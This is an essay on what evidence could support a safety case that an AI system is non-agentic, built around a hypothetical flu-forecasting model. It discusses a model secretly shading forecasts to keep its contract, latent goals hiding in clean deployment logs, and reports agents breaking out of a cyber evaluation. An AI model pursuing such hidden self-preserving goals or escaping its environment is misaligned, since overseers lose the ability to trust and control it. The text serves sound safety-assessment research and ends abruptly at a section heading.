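# What evidence would justify a safety case that an AI system is non-agentic

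## What must a safety case show when it claims that an AI system is not an agent?

An AI agent is, roughly, a program that pursues goals. It observes its surroundings, acts on them, and adjusts its actions until it reaches some outcome. Many AI systems, such as models that read X-rays or estimate tomorrow's rainfall, instead return an answer and stop. The difference matters for safety because much of what researchers fear from advanced AI, such as deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown, would help a system achieve a goal. A developer whose system only answers questions might therefore argue that it has no goals and so no reason to do these things.

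Suppose the staff of a public health agency use a language model to estimate probabilities. An analyst enters the latest hospital figures and asks how likely it is that flu admissions in the northern region will pass 400 next week, and the model returns 0.2. The model has no tools, so it cannot search the web, run code or send messages, and it keeps no memory between questions. Its developer might tell the agency that it is safe because it is not an agent. That statement could mean three quite different things, and whether it is justified depends on which one the developer means. Evidence that settles one of these claims may have little bearing on another.

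### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe what one would look like for the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

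A safety case has a top-level objective, which is a claim about outcomes. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a less than one in ten million chance per year that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths. Arguments break the objective down into smaller claims that would together establish it, and evidence, such as test results or expert judgement, supports those claims. The case also states its scope, the conditions under which all of this holds.

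A claim about agency depends heavily on the safety case's scope. For an AI system, the scope is effectively an operating envelope, meaning the stated inputs, tools, permissions and users for which the case claims to hold. The forecaster's envelope might cover only probability questions in text, sent by the agency's own analysts to one fixed version of the model with no tools and no memory. Buhl and colleagues also want the scope to list which later changes the case tolerates and which require a new one. Their sketch includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model. Once the system improves beyond that buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

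A safety case must also address defeaters, which are reasons to doubt one of its steps. The developer must either answer each defeater or openly accept it as residual risk. For the forecaster, one defeater is that the logs cover only one mild winter. Another is that the model may bias its forecasts towards whatever keeps it in use. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat residual risk as one of four angles for judging how much confidence a case deserves, along with its logic, its probabilities and how well it survives deliberate objection.

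The objective of a safety case has to concern outcomes. Being a non-agent is a property of the product, so it can serve as a premise but not as the objective, and the developer must still show that a system without goals is safe enough. A forecaster without goals can still be badly wrong about an epidemic, or give a malicious user useful answers. The nonprofit LawZero has built a formal argument for a predictor of this kind, but acknowledges in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the argument covers neither honest one-off mistakes nor deliberate misuse.

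### Why rest a case on the absence of goals

The easiest safety case for an AI system is that it is not capable enough to do serious harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument and expect early safety cases to rely on it. Google DeepMind has published one, which outside reviewers have since examined. Buhl and colleagues also expect these arguments to fail as models become more capable and cross the thresholds on which they depend. The developer will then have to argue that the system will not use its abilities to do serious harm.

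The absence of goals is an attractive argument of that second kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that self-preservation and control over one's environment help with almost any goal, so a capable system may come to seek them even when its assigned goal is harmless. If so, checking that a system's goals are benign is an unreliable way to establish safety, whereas a system with no goals would avoid these hazards however intelligent it was.

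In Buhl and colleagues' account, reviewers assume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, so the burden of proof falls on the developer. This burden is hard to meet when the claim is that a system lacks something, because the natural evidence is that nobody has found it. Feakins and colleagues object to AI safety cases that rely on this kind of evidence. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in test flights is only one part of the argument. They also fault a published template for basing a claim of "no risk" directly on test evidence, with no argument in between. A safety case for a non-agentic system could easily have the same fault. A developer who ran 500 tests and saw no goal-seeking has evidence, but still has the much harder task of explaining why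 those tests would have revealed goal-seeking if there had been any.

There is also little practical experience to draw on. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

### Three ingredients of agency

What would a system have to lack in order not to be an agent? Bengio and colleagues name three ingredients of agency, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that a system has been given, such as internet access, code execution or memory. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal, and to act accordingly. The dangers they describe need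 all three together, so removing any one should be enough to avert most kinds of loss of control. (Most, in their wording, and not all. They restrict two of the three in their own design, for redundancy.)

Removing a system's affordances is different from removing its goals, but developers can easily confuse the two. As Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scientist AI*, a clever, goal-directed system with no affordances cannot affect the world, while a clever system with vast affordances and no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. The health agency can check whether its forecaster lacks affordances by reading its configuration and permissions. That check provides no evidence about the model itself, and an engineer could easily make the result out of date by adding a web connection. A lack of goals would be a property of the model and would survive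 the web connection, but nobody can verify it from a list of permissions.

The affordance claim is also rarely completely true. Bengio and colleagues note that even an AI system in a sealed computer environment has some affordances, because it interacts with human operators. The forecaster outputs only a number, but the agency opens wards and buys antivirals based on it, so an answer of 0.6 where the data support 0.2 redirects money and nurses. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

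Goal-directedness is harder to define, as an example from Bengio and colleagues shows. They argue that a classifier trained in the ordinary way, by log likelihood, has no preference, but one that puts double weight on one class does. Suppose the evidence supports a probability *p* of an outbreak. Ordinary training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and the average penalty is lowest when the model reports *p*. If the developer counts every outbreak twice, the average penalty is lowest when the model reports 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is about 18% when *p* is 10%.

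A useful definition for a safety case is that a system is goal-directed when it chooses outputs because of the outcomes they bring about. This is stricter than counting any bias as a goal. The double-weighted model overstates the risk of an outbreak whether or not anybody reads its answer, so by this definition it is biased but not goal-directed. Comparing forecasts with what later happened would reveal a bias whether or not it came from goal-directedness. Testing for goal-directedness itself requires checking whether the answers change when their consequences change.

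The forecaster would more easily count as non-agentic under other definitions. The field has no consensus on what agency is, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) reserves the word for persistent computation that decides for itself when to act, and *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) includes independent operation and persistence in the face of obstacles among its measures. A model that keeps no memory and produces output only when prompted would count as non-agentic by most of these criteria, whatever is going on inside it. That seems too easy a test for a safety case. The lack of memory in particular gives less assurance than one might think, because the model's weights (the numbers that training fixes) are the same for every question, so a preference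 stored in them could push every answer in the same direction. A safety case should therefore use "non-agentic" to mean "not goal-directed", and count memory and autonomy among the affordances.

### The model and the system around it

The agency deploys the model inside a scaffold, the ordinary code that calls a model, gives it tools and acts on its outputs. The forecaster's scaffold is just a web form that passes the analyst's question to the model and displays the number it returns. The deployed system is the model plus this scaffold, and either the model or the whole system can be an agent when the other is not.

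An engineer at the agency could write a slightly longer scaffold that asks the model how likely admissions are to fall below 300 if the agency sends out public message A, and then asks the same about messages B and C. The scaffold sends the message with the highest probability, feeds the following week's admissions back in, and repeats. The model is unchanged and still only estimates probabilities, but the system now chooses actions for their outcomes, which makes it goal-directed. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that a user could turn their proposed non-agentic system into an agent, deliberately or by accident, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers.

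A model may also have a preference about outcomes that the whole system never shows, for example because a scaffold rounds every forecast to the nearest 10% and discards the rest of the model's output. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) argues for similar reasons that safety cases should treat the whole system in its context. A developer who claims "non-agentic" therefore has to specify whether the claim covers the model, the whole deployed system, or only the system's behaviour in one use.

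### Three versions of the claim

Here are the three claims that the developer of the forecaster might be making.

- (a) The present-use claim: the system shows no goal-directed behaviour in its present use. When the agency's analysts ask their usual questions through the web form, the forecaster never gives an answer because of what that answer will bring about.
- (b) The envelope claim: the deployed system shows no goal-directed behaviour anywhere in a named envelope of tools and permissions. The agency could add web search, a memory of past questions and a code interpreter, in any combination, and the forecaster would still answer without regard to the effects of its answers.
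- (c) The no-latent-goals claim: the model has no goals that any tools or stakes would bring out. Someone could connect it to email and a bank account, or tell it that its next forecast decides whether the agency replaces it, and it would still not begin to choose answers for their effects.

Each of these is a claim of absence, so a single clear counterexample would refute it. Claims (a) to (c) differ in the range of cases the developer has to search before the lack of a counterexample is meaningful evidence.

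Claim (a) covers only one configuration and a stream of questions that the agency can log. Supporting it is still not trivial, because a log records the answer 0.2 and not the reason for it. But the developer is at least examining the setting that the claim covers.

For (b), the developer has to vouch for the system's behavior in conditions that may never have occurred. Three optional tools make eight combinations, which a team could test one by one. Ten permissions that the agency can switch on or off make 1,024, before anyone varies the questions or the stakes of the answers. The developer can then test only a sample, and the safety case needs an argument that the untested combinations resemble the tested ones. The envelope keeps this manageable because it is finite and the developer, who wrote it, can narrow it to make the claim easier to defend.

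Claim (c) has no such boundary. "Any tools or stakes" includes tools that nobody has built, so no finite set of tests can cover it, and the developer needs a reason to believe it based on how the model works or was made. The claim is also too broad as written. Bengio and colleagues observe that even a language model trained only to predict human text will act out a goal if the prompt supplies one, since people with goals wrote the text. If goals acted out this way count, (c) is false of nearly any model that can imitate a person. The defensible version is that the model has no goals of its own. The system-level claim then has to cover goals that come from a prompt or scaffold.

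Claim (b) includes (a) if the present use lies inside the envelope. But (c), the hardest of the three to support, does not imply (b), because the engineer's scaffold with its three public messages can make a goal-directed system out of a model that has no goals. A developer who had established (c) would still have to examine the scaffold.

The version a developer needs depends largely on who controls the tools. The health agency runs its own forecaster, so (a) could be enough, provided that the agency treats the old safety case as invalid once the forecaster gets any new permission. If the agency expects to add tools over the coming year, it needs (b), with those tools named in advance. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control what tools the model is given or how high the stakes are when it is used. That developer needs (c) to claim that the model is safe because it has no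 goals.

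## How is it measured whether behaviour fits a description without goals?

A health agency that runs its own flu forecaster may need only claim (a), that the system shows no goal-directed behaviour in its present use. The agency's main evidence is a log of questions and answers. The developer could write a rule that mentions no goals, such as "report how often admissions passed the threshold after similar weeks in past winters", and show that it predicts the logged answers well. This is deployment-fit evidence, evidence that a description without goals predicts what the system did in actual use.

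A good fit proves very little on its own, because every program has a goal-free description that predicts its behaviour almost perfectly. For the forecaster, that description is the model's weights and the arithmetic that turns them into outputs, and even a program built to win at chess has one like it. The developer therefore has to compare whether a description without goals predicts the behaviour as well as one with goals, and whether it is about as simple. The philosopher Daniel Dennett worked out the idea behind this comparison in the 1970s, and computer scientists have since quantified it in at least two ways.

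### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways a person playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. The first is the physical stance, in which the player treats the computer as a physical object and traces the electricity through its circuits until a move comes out. This would work in principle but take an absurd amount of labour. The second is the design stance, in which the player follows the program's instructions by hand, assuming that nothing breaks. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the player assumes that the computer has information about the position and wants to win, works out the best move, and expects the computer to make it.

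Dennett calls something an intentional system if people can predict its behaviour, at least sometimes, by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He does not claim that a chess computer really has desires. He also makes the label relative to whoever is predicting. The same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

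This definition seems to apply to everything, a problem that Dennett (1981) raises in *True Believers* with the example of the lectern in his lecture room. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and the lectern does stay there. Dennett rejects this description because the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit what everyone already knew, that the lectern would not move. Ascribing a goal is justified when it lets people predict things they could not have predicted as easily without it. The systems he counts as having beliefs are those whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in great quantity.

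*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the simplicity of descriptions with and without goals for three more of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is better described without goals, because Newton's laws predict its parabolic path directly, while "it wants to reach the ground" leaves the path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The paper's game-playing example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can play at a high level by going straight from a position to a move, without searching through possible continuations. A mechanical description of the network would be a very long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

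AlphaGo's policy network merely turns inputs into outputs, yet the intentional stance works better on it than anything else a person could use in practice. A developer therefore can't show that a description without goals best fits a system such as the flu forecaster just by pointing out that it turns inputs into outputs.

For borderline cases like the thermostat, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests checking whether a goal unifies different behaviours. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. A physiological account is unlikely to reveal anything that these behaviours share with each other but not with the rest of what the animal does, whereas the goal of finding food groups them together. A thermostat has only one way of warming a room, so the rule about its switch already covers everything a goal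 would group. To apply Bennett's idea to the forecaster, the agency would look for many different kinds of answer that all serve one outcome. For example, the forecaster might overstate risk in one region, understate it in another and use flattering wording in a third, with no common explanation except that each makes the agency more likely to renew the contract.

### Agents and devices on a grid

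Orseau and colleagues express the comparison as a probability. In their method, an observer watches a system that receives an input and returns an output at each step, and considers two hypotheses about it.

The first hypothesis is that the system is a device, meaning that some rule gives the probability of each output from the inputs and outputs so far. The observer doesn't know which rule, so the method takes a weighted average of many rules, called a mixture, and calculates *D*, the probability of the observed outputs under this mixture.

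The second hypothesis is that the system is an agent. Given a goal and a model of the surroundings, the observer works out which action is best at each step. The agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, the error rate. The observer knows neither the goal nor ε, so the method averages over a list of goals and over all values of ε between 0 and 1. The result, *G*, is the probability of the observed outputs under this mixture of agents.

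If the observer initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as *G*/(*G* + *D*). Averaging also penalises flexibility, because a mixture of many goals or rules spreads its probability over everything they could have produced, and so gives less to any particular behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small walled grid containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The experimenter chooses the triangle's path, and the method is applied only to that path. Devices react only to the kind of cell in front of them and their own last move, so they have 24 possible situations and more than 10^14 possible deterministic rules. Agents have only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

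The table gives the negative logarithm of *D* and *G* for each path. Lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of 1 between the two columns multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
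| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another (agents keep one goal) | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| The same path (agents may switch goals) | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes the odds more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The odds are even higher for the clumsy route to the blue balloon, which took nearly twice as many steps as needed. That balloon is hard to reach, so it is hard to explain why a system got there without assuming it had that goal.

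The wall-following result is weaker than it looks because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals tested. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to describe the path as "it wants to avoid walls", and that the temptation fades once a simple rule about turning explains it. But the experiment did not score that description. The agent score of 45.55 shows only that chasing balloons is a bad explanation of the path. A safety case could easily have the same gap. If a developer compares the forecaster's rule with four far-fetched goals, the rule will fit better, but the comparison will not have tested the plausible goal that nobody listed.

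On the random path, an observer who gave each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either mixture. The mixtures' scores still translate into a 92% probability that the system is a device, because the device description did slightly less badly than the other. A developer who reports such a probability should therefore also report how well the device description predicted the behaviour compared with guessing.

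I find the path with two balloons the most worrying of these results for a safety case.

The same path looked overwhelmingly like the work of a device if agents were assumed to keep one goal throughout, but overwhelmingly like the work of an agent if they could occasionally change goals.

A forecaster that pursued a goal only occasionally could go undetected in the same way. Suppose that on each ordinary question, the goal-free rule gives the logged answer 1.2 times the probability that the description "shades its answers to stay in use" gives it. Over 50 such questions, this advantage grows to 1.2^50, or odds of about 9,100 to 1 in favour of the rule. If the forecaster then shades its answer to one high-stakes question, and the goal description gives that answer ten times the probability that the rule does, the odds still favour the rule by about 910 to 1. To detect the exception, the assessor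 would have to compare the rule with a description in which the goal operates only when the stakes are high.

### How the list of goals changes the verdict

The formulas of Orseau and colleagues are simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the triangle takes ten identical steps straight towards the red balloon, and each step is the single best move for reaching it.

An agent that wants the red balloon and has error rate ε would take all ten steps with probability (1 − ε)^10. Averaged over every ε from 0 to 1, this comes to 1/11. If the list has four equally weighted goals, the red balloon contributes a quarter of 1/11, so *G* is at least 1/44. (The other three goals can only add to it.)

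The calculation for the device assumes that all ten steps happen in the same situation, with an empty cell ahead and the same last move. The device mixture starts with equal probabilities for the four moves and updates them after each move. Its probability for ten identical moves is 3! × 10!/13!, or 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore at least (1/44)/(1/44 + 1/286), or about 0.87.

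If the assessor instead lists 1,000 equally weighted goals, of which only the red balloon fits the path, the red balloon's share of *G* falls to 1/11,000 and the probability of an agent falls to about 0.03, even though the ten steps are the same. With *N* goals, that probability is roughly 26/(26 + *N*), so a device becomes more probable than an agent once the list has more than 26 goals.

The assessor's choice of devices has just as much influence. With four goals again, the assessor could give half of the device weight to four simple rules: always go up, always go down, always go left and always go right. One of these rules predicts the path perfectly, so *D* would rise to a little over 1/8 and the probability of an agent would drop from 0.87 to 0.15.

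The example simplifies the grid slightly. The first step has no previous move, so it might count as a separate situation. *D* would then be 1/880, and the probabilities would be 0.95 with four goals and 0.07 with 1,000, so the verdict would still reverse.

An assessor cannot avoid these choices by allowing every possible rule, because a program that plans towards a goal is also a computable rule. Orseau and colleagues consider this option, with each computable rule weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that shorter programs count for more. The device mixture would then contain planners, and describing an agent as a device would add at most the length of the planning program to the description, however long the log. A safety case that claims "a description without goals fits" therefore has to exclude descriptions that themselves search for ways to reach an outcome. Otherwise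 the best-fitting "device" might contain a goal-seeker.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same idea of Dennett's but measures how much better than chance a goal predicts what a system does. This measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can see which. To measure how goal-directed the mouse is towards the cheese, an assessor writes down a causal model with three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese. The assessor then specifies a utility function, which scores how good each outcome would be, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

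The assessor then needs to know what a mouse with this goal would do, which depends on how competent the mouse is. For each level of success a mouse could have, MEG takes the most random (maximum-entropy) behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything more about the mouse. In a single decision like this one, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows, it chooses the better action more reliably. The assessor picks the β that best predicts the real mouse's moves. The score is the average logarithm of the probability given to those moves, minus the same quantity for a uniform guess.

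Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is ln 2, at which the model mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The model's average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because MEG measures how far the result differs from chance in either direction.

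MacDermott and colleagues note that observational data alone, such as a log of the forecaster's answers, is not enough to compute MEG, because the assessor must be able to run other policies in the same environment and see what happens. The health agency would have to know what would have happened to admissions, spending or its own contract with the developer if the forecaster had answered 0.6 instead of 0.2. A simulation might supply this, but the MEG score would then depend on the simulation.

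MEG is also zero for any outcome that the system cannot affect. If nobody at the agency reads the forecasts, the forecaster's score for influencing flu admissions is zero, whatever preferences its weights may contain. That score could change as soon as somebody started to act on the forecasts. A low score is therefore evidence about claim (a), or about one configuration at a time within claim (b), but little evidence about claim (c), that the model has no latent goals.

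### What a low score means when nobody knows the goal

A developer who wants to show that a system has no goals will seldom have one particular goal in mind. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the assessor name a class of utility functions, and they take the highest score that any of them achieves. Adding goals to the class can't lower the true score. This is an advantage for a safety case over the mixture of agents on the grid, where a long list of irrelevant goals made an agent look like a device.

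The class of goals can't be unlimited, though. If it includes goals about the system's own outputs, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, because one can always say, as with the lectern, that it wanted to produce exactly what it produced. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs would not be very informative. To score the forecaster, the assessor would have to name outcomes beyond its answer, such as antiviral purchases or the renewal of the contract. If the forecaster's real goal concerns some other outcome, the score may be misleadingly low.

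MacDermott and colleagues represent the unknown utility function with a neural network and adjust it step by step to improve the prediction. This search can also get stuck before it finds the best-fitting goal, so in general the algorithm gives only a lower bound on the true score. If the reported score is 0.02, the true score could be much higher. A lower bound is useful for showing that a system is goal-directed, but a safety case for a non-agentic system needs an upper bound.

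MacDermott and colleagues ran experiments on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where the system has to travel from one top corner to the other without falling off the cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. When they made the system's moves more random, its score fell towards zero, both for the true goal and for the best goal that the search could find. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The score for the true goal fell even though the system still behaved optimally, because achieving a goal is weak evidence of aiming at it when many ways of behaving would achieve it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the system always went to the nearest target squares, which fitted the goal of reaching those squares in particular.

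The forecaster could have an easy goal of this sort, such as getting its contract renewed. If the agency would renew the contract after almost any sensible set of forecasts, the forecaster would have little need to do anything unusual, and its score for that goal would be low. The goal might affect its answers only when renewal was in doubt.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

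Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure whether behaviour fits a description without goals. In their view, a score describes the relation between a system and the formal model someone chose for it, not an underlying property of the system. They have similar doubts about using a system's internals to measure whether it has goals.

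Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's arguments use strange versions of the mouse example. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good for finding it, so a mouse that searches for cheese looks the same as one that wanders about. MEG gives both mice zero. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that zero is also the highest score any mouse could get there, so it does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. They regard problems like this as technical and fairly easy to fix. One partial fix is to report the highest attainable score next to the actual one, so that a reader could tell a mouse that scored 0 out of 0.69 from one that scored 0 out of 0.

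Rajcic and Søgaard also raise a more fundamental objection about granularity, arguing that there is no general way to tell a goal from a slightly more specific version of it. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. The forecaster's supposed goal of "staying in use" is equally vague. It could mean keeping this contract, keeping any contract, or pleasing the analyst who is asking.

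For a safety case, however, it often isn't necessary to know which version is right, because granularity is a serious obstacle to identifying a system's goals but a smaller one to determining whether it has any. In the example of ten steps towards the red balloon, each of the four goals could be split into 250 finer ones, such as wanting the balloon now or wanting it for later. There would then be 1,000 goals, but 250 of them would predict the path, so *G* would still be 1/44 and the probability of an agent would still be about 0.87. The result stays the same as long as the finer goals predict the same behaviour as the original goal and divide its weight between them. The earlier drop to 0.03 came from adding goals that predicted different behaviour.

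Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG models one agent in surroundings that do not respond strategically. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on how the other one decides, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. People respond to the forecaster too. Analysts may rephrase a question after an answer they distrust, and hospital managers may change their plans, which changes the admissions the forecaster has to predict. A model that leaves this out could miss a goal that the forecaster pursues by influencing how staff react.

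Dennett considered whether being an intentional system depends only on the observer. This matters to developers because, if agency depended on what the observer finds convenient, a developer could make a system less of an agent just by getting better at reading its weights. Dennett answers that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it then predicts is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares. He also accepts as a fact that two rival interpretations of the same person may fit about equally well.

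One possible reply to the objection is that a measure that depends on a chosen set of models can still be useful if the assessor fixes the set in advance. Before looking at the logs, the assessor would write down the outcomes, the goals, the goal-free rules, their weights and the score that would count as a failure. Anyone could then repeat the calculation and get the same answer, and nobody could invent a goal or rule afterwards to fit the result, as one can with the lectern. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that the assumptions are stated up front and the measures are used only in suitable settings.

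If the list of goals is fixed in advance, it matters who writes it. A developer who wanted a low probability of agency could add 996 irrelevant goals to the four balloons and announce the list before the test, so an outside reviewer would be a better choice. The safety case could also report separately how well the best single goal predicts the path. In the ten-step example, that goal predicts it 26 times better than the device mixture, and adding irrelevant goals to the list would not lower this figure. However, a long list could inflate it, because one of the goals may fit a short log by luck.

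Even a well-chosen list does not help when a goal and a goal-free rule predict the same answers. The agency presumably keeps the forecaster because it is accurate, so the goal-free rule "it reports its best estimate" and the goal "it gives whatever answer will keep it in use" lead to the same forecasts. Observing those forecasts does not change the assessor's initial probability that the forecaster is an agent. To tell the two descriptions apart, the agency needs cases in which the accurate answer differs from the answer that keeps the forecaster in use, and its logs may not contain any.

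## How much can observed deployments prove?

The flu forecaster's log records the model's answers to analysts' questions during a real winter. A test can only imitate those conditions, and whoever writes it has to guess which questions matter. The log contains the questions analysts actually ask, in the proportions they ask them, including badly worded ones that a tester would be unlikely to think of. The agency keeps the log anyway, so using it as evidence requires no extra data collection. At 40 questions per working day, it grows by about 10,000 entries a year.

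These advantages count most for claim (a), that the system shows no goal-directed behaviour in its present use. The log is a sample of the behaviour this claim covers, so the developer doesn't have to argue that a test resembles the real job. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) advises developers to make explicit claims because no system is dependable under all conditions, and claim (a) is about as explicit as a claim about agency can be. The log could also refute the claim. For example, if a forecaster exaggerated risks over the winter in whichever region was about to review its contract, an auditor could probably find the pattern in the log.

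### When two explanations predict the same log

The main objection to deployment-fit evidence has three premises.

1. Some goal-directed model would give the same outputs as a goal-free model on every input in the log.
2. Observations change the odds between two hypotheses only through the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observations under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other.
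3. If the two models give the same outputs with the same probabilities on every logged input, the likelihood ratio is 1.

The log therefore doesn't change the relative odds of these two models. An assessor who initially thinks the goal-directed model is a tenth as likely as the other should still think so after ten million queries. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the data do not determine which explanation is true.

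The second and third premises are just probability theory, so the argument depends on the first. That premise is plausible for the forecaster because accurate answers are usually also the ones that keep it in use. A narrow deployment makes the premise more plausible. Limiting the ways the forecaster can influence anything reduces the harm a hidden goal could do, but it also leaves fewer opportunities to detect that goal.

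The log can still rule out goals that would have visibly affected the forecaster's answers by now. Suppose an assessor initially assigns a 90% probability to the forecaster having no goals, 6% to it having a goal that would visibly distort ordinary answers, and 4% to it having a goal that would change nothing in an ordinary year. A year without visible distortion rules out the second possibility, so the probability that the forecaster has a goal falls from 10% to 0.04/0.94, or about 4.3%. More ordinary years would not lower it further.

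Even claim (a), if read strictly, is open to this objection. A forecaster that gives accurate answers to keep its contract is choosing them for their effects, even though its log looks perfect. The agency has little reason to care about this as long as the answers stay the same, because an accurate forecast is equally useful whatever produced it.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that shows how little behaviour can reveal about what produces it. A person can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a very large team could in principle list all the ones in which one party's replies are sensible. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. It answers each later reply in the same way, by matching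 the whole conversation so far. The machine could keep up a sensible conversation for an hour on any subject, but Block thinks that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

The same construction works for goals. Programmers who wanted the agency to renew its contract could fill a table with the answers most likely to achieve that. The machine's behaviour would fit that goal very well, even though the machine was only looking up entries. A system with a goal of its own could also give the answers in an honest table for as long as that served its goal, and its behaviour would fit a description without goals. So a good fit to either kind of description does not prove whether the machine has a goal.

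In a more everyday example from Block, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Each grandmaster faces an opponent who seems to be trying brilliantly to win, but Jones is using a method he got from a comic book. Language models learn from text by people who had goals, so an assessor who sees apparently purposeful answers has to consider whether the model is reproducing patterns from that text, much as Jones copies the grandmasters' moves.

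*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes Block's conclusion and argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not the nature of its internal processes. A safety case doesn't have to settle this dispute about intelligence, because Block's machine matches an intelligent speaker on every possible input, and two systems that matched on every possible input would be equally safe. The developer's problem is that two models can match on the 10,000 questions in the log and still differ on the next one.

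### Does simplicity favour the goal-free explanation?

A developer could reply that people rely on past behaviour all the time. A bridge's record is consistent with the theory that it will hold every day except next Tuesday, but people will still cross it that day because nothing supports the exception.

This reply rules out the lookup table. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^80 strings of twenty words, so no physical machine could store an answer to each one. A real model that answers varied questions well must contain something much more compact that generalises. The reply also counts against arbitrary exceptions. Under the length-based weights that Orseau and colleagues consider, an exception that takes 20 bits to describe lowers the hypothesis's prior probability by a factor of about a million.

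It is reasonable to predict future answers from past ones when next week's questions resemble last week's and no relevant condition has changed. After 10,000 sound answers about regional flu admissions, the agency has good reason to expect another sound one tomorrow.

However, a goal doesn't need an arbitrary exception to distort only some forecasts. "Give your best estimate" and "give the answer that keeps you in use" are about equally short. A system following the second rule would forecast accurately in ordinary weeks, but distort its forecast when an accurate one would embarrass the official who signs the contract. Because one rule produces both behaviors, a preference for simple rules barely counts against it. The length of a rule in a neural network's weights is also more relevant than its length in English, and nobody knows how long either rule would be in the weights.

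Orseau and colleagues observe that an initial bias towards some hypotheses fades quickly as the record of behaviour gets longer. But a longer record can't help the assessor choose between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour. That choice depends entirely on the prior, which the developer has to defend with evidence about how the model works or how it was made.

### What a million clean queries show

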